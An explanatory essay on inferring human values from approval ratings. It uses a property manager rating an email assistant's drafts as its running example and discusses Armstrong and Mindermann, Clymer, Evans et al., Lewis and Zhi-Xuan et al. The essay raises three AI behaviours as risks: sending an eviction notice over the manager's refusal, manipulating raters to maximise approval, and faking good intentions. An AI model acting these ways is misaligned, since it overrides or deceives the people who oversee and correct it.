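Even in familiar cases, behaviour doesn't reveal what a person wants unless the observer assumes something about her mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove this by dividing a person into two parts. The *reward function*, *R*, is what she wants. The *planner*, *p*, is whatever turns her wants into actions, including all her biases and errors. Her behaviour, π, is the result of applying the planner to the reward function:

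*p*(*R*) = π

An observer sees only π and has to work out both *p* and *R*. Suppose the manager's log looks like this:

| Draft | Thumbs-ups per 100 |
|---|---|
| Promises a day, with a visit in the calendar | 90 |
| Promises a day, with no visit in the calendar | 90 |
| Says the day is uncertain, with a visit in the calendar | 30 |
| Says the day is uncertain, with no visit in the calendar | 30 |

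The manager may value accuracy but misjudge it, because she never opens the calendar and assumes that a confident draft is correct. Or she may value reassurance and judge it well. Both explanations predict exactly these numbers, so a judge that predicted her clicks perfectly would give the same scores in either case. But she needs a different assistant depending on which explanation is true. When the calendar is empty, a manager who values accuracy needs a draft that states this, while one who values reassurance would be happy with a promise.

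The log also fits much stranger explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann show that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner, because the planner can produce that behaviour regardless of what the person wants. More data wouldn't help, because the proof holds even if the observer knows what she would do in every situation. Whatever the assistant does, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes the assistant's choice at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

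A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both *p* and *R*. Unfortunately, three useless explanations are among the simplest:

- She wants to do exactly what she does, and always succeeds.
- She wants nothing at all, and just behaves this way.
- She wants the opposite of everything she does, and always fails.

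Some explanations of a rater's approval need little more than a description of her behaviour, which any explanation has to produce anyway. A realistic account would probably be longer, because it would also have to say how much a confident tone misleads her, and when. Armstrong and Mindermann give reasons to expect this but can't prove it. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of those people would need to include the strength of the effect, which seemed to be greater for chocolate than for wine.

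They do prove that the realistic account has a mirror image of about the same length, in any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. The mirror image reverses both what she wants and how she pursues it, so her behaviour stays the same. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish her values from their opposite.

People manage to understand each other and often agree about when someone is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share *normative assumptions* (beliefs about what others tend to want and how they tend to go wrong), and that a machine would need some of these too.

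To interpret the log, the developer could make one such assumption, that the manager judges better when she knows more. If he showed her the calendar beside each draft and her approval of false promises fell from 90 to 10 per cent, he could reasonably conclude that she had valued accuracy all along. Someone could still argue that she had valued reassurance and the calendar had merely spoiled it. The developer needs his assumption to reject that argument. Few people would object to the assumption, but he can't derive it from her clicks.

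### Can a system judge better than its rater?

If the manager's ratings contain mistakes, a perfect prediction of them will contain the same mistakes. Yudkowsky raised this problem in an online discussion. In his example, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, runs an essay contest to find out what it is getting wrong about AI, and the judges give the prize to a reassuring essay that says the risk is even smaller than they thought. He asked how anyone could use such ratings to produce an AI with better views than the judges have.

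Combining many judges' ratings would help if their mistakes were unrelated, but not if they all like reassurance, as in Yudkowsky's example. Training on ratings can also produce work that the raters couldn't do themselves, such as the simulated robot's backflip. But those raters could see whether the robot had landed upright, while the contest judges can't easily tell whether an essay about future AI is right.

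Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, answered that a developer could train a system to imitate how people improve their views, rather than to repeat their current ones. He agreed that a system trained to repeat current views would do much worse than people who had far longer to think. Under his proposal, the developer would give the system new evidence and check that it revised its views as reasonably as the most reasonable people would. If the system passed this check and wasn't faking its good intentions, Clymer expected its conclusions after long reasoning to be about as good as people's would be.

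The email assistant could learn this way. Suppose the manager approves a promise of a Thursday visit, then opens the calendar, finds no visit listed and withdraws her approval. Training on her first click teaches the assistant to make such promises, but training on her change of mind could teach it to check the calendar. It could then apply her own method to every draft, which she doesn't have time to do, and catch false promises she would have approved. So Clymer does have an answer to Yudkowsky's question, because a record of how people change their minds contains information that a list of their verdicts doesn't.

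Somebody has to decide which changes of mind are reasonable, and judges who prefer a reassuring essay will probably also approve of an AI that finds reassuring evidence convincing. The manager learns of some mistakes when an engineer fails to turn up, but people who misjudge the danger of a future AI may not learn of their mistake until it is too late.

One critic therefore pressed Clymer to explain why good reasoning on questions people can check should carry over to questions they can't. Clymer's conditions don't fully explain this. He wants the system to look very competent and safe to people, which is another form of approval. His proposal seems promising for subjects in which people regularly find out they were wrong, but it is unproven for the subject Yudkowsky asked about.

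### What she would say after more thought

The developer can still try to collect better judgments than quick clicks. A student can tell within seconds that a video lecture is inaudible, but may need five hours to find its factual errors, so collecting millions of careful ratings would cost far too much. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) hoped to predict careful judgments from a small set of careful ones and a larger set of quick ones.

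More than 800 people made about 25,000 judgments of the probability that various statements were true. Some statements called for rough estimates, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. People couldn't look anything up for these. They answered within 15 seconds, could revise during the next minute, and then had three more minutes to revise again. Other statements were claims by politicians and journalists. People could research these online, and the final stage lasted up to six minutes.

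The researchers concluded that their data had serious limitations. The slow judgments were significantly more accurate than the fast ones, but by less than the researchers had expected. They also couldn't separate real differences between people from noise, so they couldn't predict one person's answers from those of similar people. And the questions varied in ways that the algorithms of 2018 couldn't use. Language models may have solved that last problem, but a better algorithm won't make people's answers less noisy or a few extra minutes of thought more useful.

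The manager's careful judgments may differ more from her quick ones, because she can look up the answer. In an hour a month, she could rate 360 drafts at ten seconds each, or 12 at five minutes each with the calendar and the lease open. She could also split the hour between 120 quick ratings and 8 careful ones. If she rated some drafts both ways, the developer could see when her verdict changed. But he couldn't rely on the quick ratings indefinitely. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments*, a set of slides about the project, warns that optimising for fast judgments might also satisfy slow ones at first but will ultimately diverge from them.

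### What she would approve of if she knew everything

In *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), the philosopher David Lewis proposed that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. On a view like this, the manager can sincerely approve a false promise and still be wrong, because she wouldn't have valued it if she had known it was false.

Lewis recognised that the definition raises further questions, which a developer would have to answer before using it. One is which conditions are ideal. For a repair email, they might include having the calendar, the lease and the tenant's earlier messages to hand. Another is who "we" are, since the tenants and the manager might value different emails. A third is what attitude counts as valuing something. If the manager enjoys reassurance but wishes she didn't, it isn't obvious whether she values it.

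Murphy (1999) reports an objection by the philosopher Connie Rosati. To assess the different ways she could live, a person would need so much information that acquiring it would transform her. What the transformed person wants might then have no authority over the actual one. Murphy doesn't consider such worries decisive. The objection has little force when the question is when a repair will happen, because checking a calendar doesn't transform the manager. It matters more when a person asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband, and the answer depends on what a much-changed version of her would want.

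### Judging the assistant by its role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant. They point out that ratings usually measure something narrower than what a person wants. Annotators who choose which of two replies follows the instructions better are judging how good each one is as a reply of that kind. The manager's thumbs-up may show that a draft is a good repair email, but it is little help in working out how the assistant should write to her mother.

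They also object to putting everything a person cares about on one scale. A single scale is reasonable for tasks like planning a trip, where people readily weigh time against comfort. But suppose the manager has to choose between leniency to a tenant in arrears and loyalty to the owner who needs the rent. She may think neither choice is better, but that doesn't make them equal. If it did, an extra pound for the owner would settle the matter, and it doesn't. A judge that gives each option a single number can't represent two options that are unequal when neither is better.

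Changing preferences cause more trouble. If the manager changes her mind because she has learned something, the developer can try to train on what she would want if better informed. But preferences also drift, or people change them on purpose, as when someone practises an art to appreciate it better. The later preferences may then be no better informed than the earlier ones, so the developer can't choose between them on that basis.

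Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead judge a system by the standards of its role. In their view, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants. When a choice is hard, it helps her understand the options and leaves the decision to her. It recognises that her deeper values can matter more than her immediate request. It also respects other people, so it might refuse to help her harm someone.

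This helps with the manager's log, where it's unclear from her clicks whether she values accuracy or reassurance. The assistant doesn't need to know which she values to see that it shouldn't tell a tenant an engineer is coming when no visit is in the calendar. This rule also protects the tenant, who can't rate the emails. The assistant can still learn from the manager's ratings how formal or brief she likes her emails to be.

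Somebody has to set the standards, however, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake to negotiate and agree on them. They reject simply adding up ratings, because a majority can overlook other people's claims. Most users might enjoy a model that can write copyrighted stories, for instance, so copyright holders might need a veto. Agreement would be hard to reach in practice, since groups such as landlords and tenants would probably write very different rules for an assistant that handles rent arrears.

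Standards of this kind still rely on human ratings. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest training assistants on people's judgments of what good assistance looks like, so a judge could still learn shortcuts and raters could still be wrong. The main change is that raters would answer a better question. The developer would ask the manager whether a good assistant would send the draft, instead of whether she likes it.

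Agreed standards can also go out of date, as can a judge that is no longer updated. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) makes a similar point about the usual training methods, which rely on people's preferences at a single point in time.

### The case for asking her anyway

The best argument for approval is that it lets a person correct the system when it is wrong about what is good for her. Suppose the assistant drafts an eviction notice because it predicts that the manager would evict the tenant if she were fully informed, but the manager refuses to send it. An assistant that needs her approval has to stop or give her a reason to change her mind, whereas one that relied on its prediction could attribute her refusal to ignorance and send the notice anyway.

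The manager's refusal might be a mistake, but the prediction of what she would decide if fully informed might also be wrong, and nobody can check it by asking a fully informed version of her. The actual manager may know something about the tenant that isn't in any file. She can also see how her decision turns out and change it, as long as the assistant hasn't already done something irreversible.

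Approval also matters because some decisions are the manager's to make. A financial adviser may be able to predict which investments a client would agree to, but he still needs her signature before he buys them. Even a perfect judge can only predict that the manager would approve a draft. It can't give permission on her behalf, and using its prediction instead of asking her takes away her chance to refuse.

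This argument supports asking people for approval, but it gives much weaker support to training a system to maximise approval. As Hibbard came to accept, a system that maximises approval can do so by changing the people who give it, and then they no longer correct it. The manager also can't correct or authorise drafts she never sees. The developer could use her careful ratings and the standards of the role to improve the assistant's drafts, and let it send routine ones without asking. But an eviction notice should wait for her answer, however confidently the judge predicts it.
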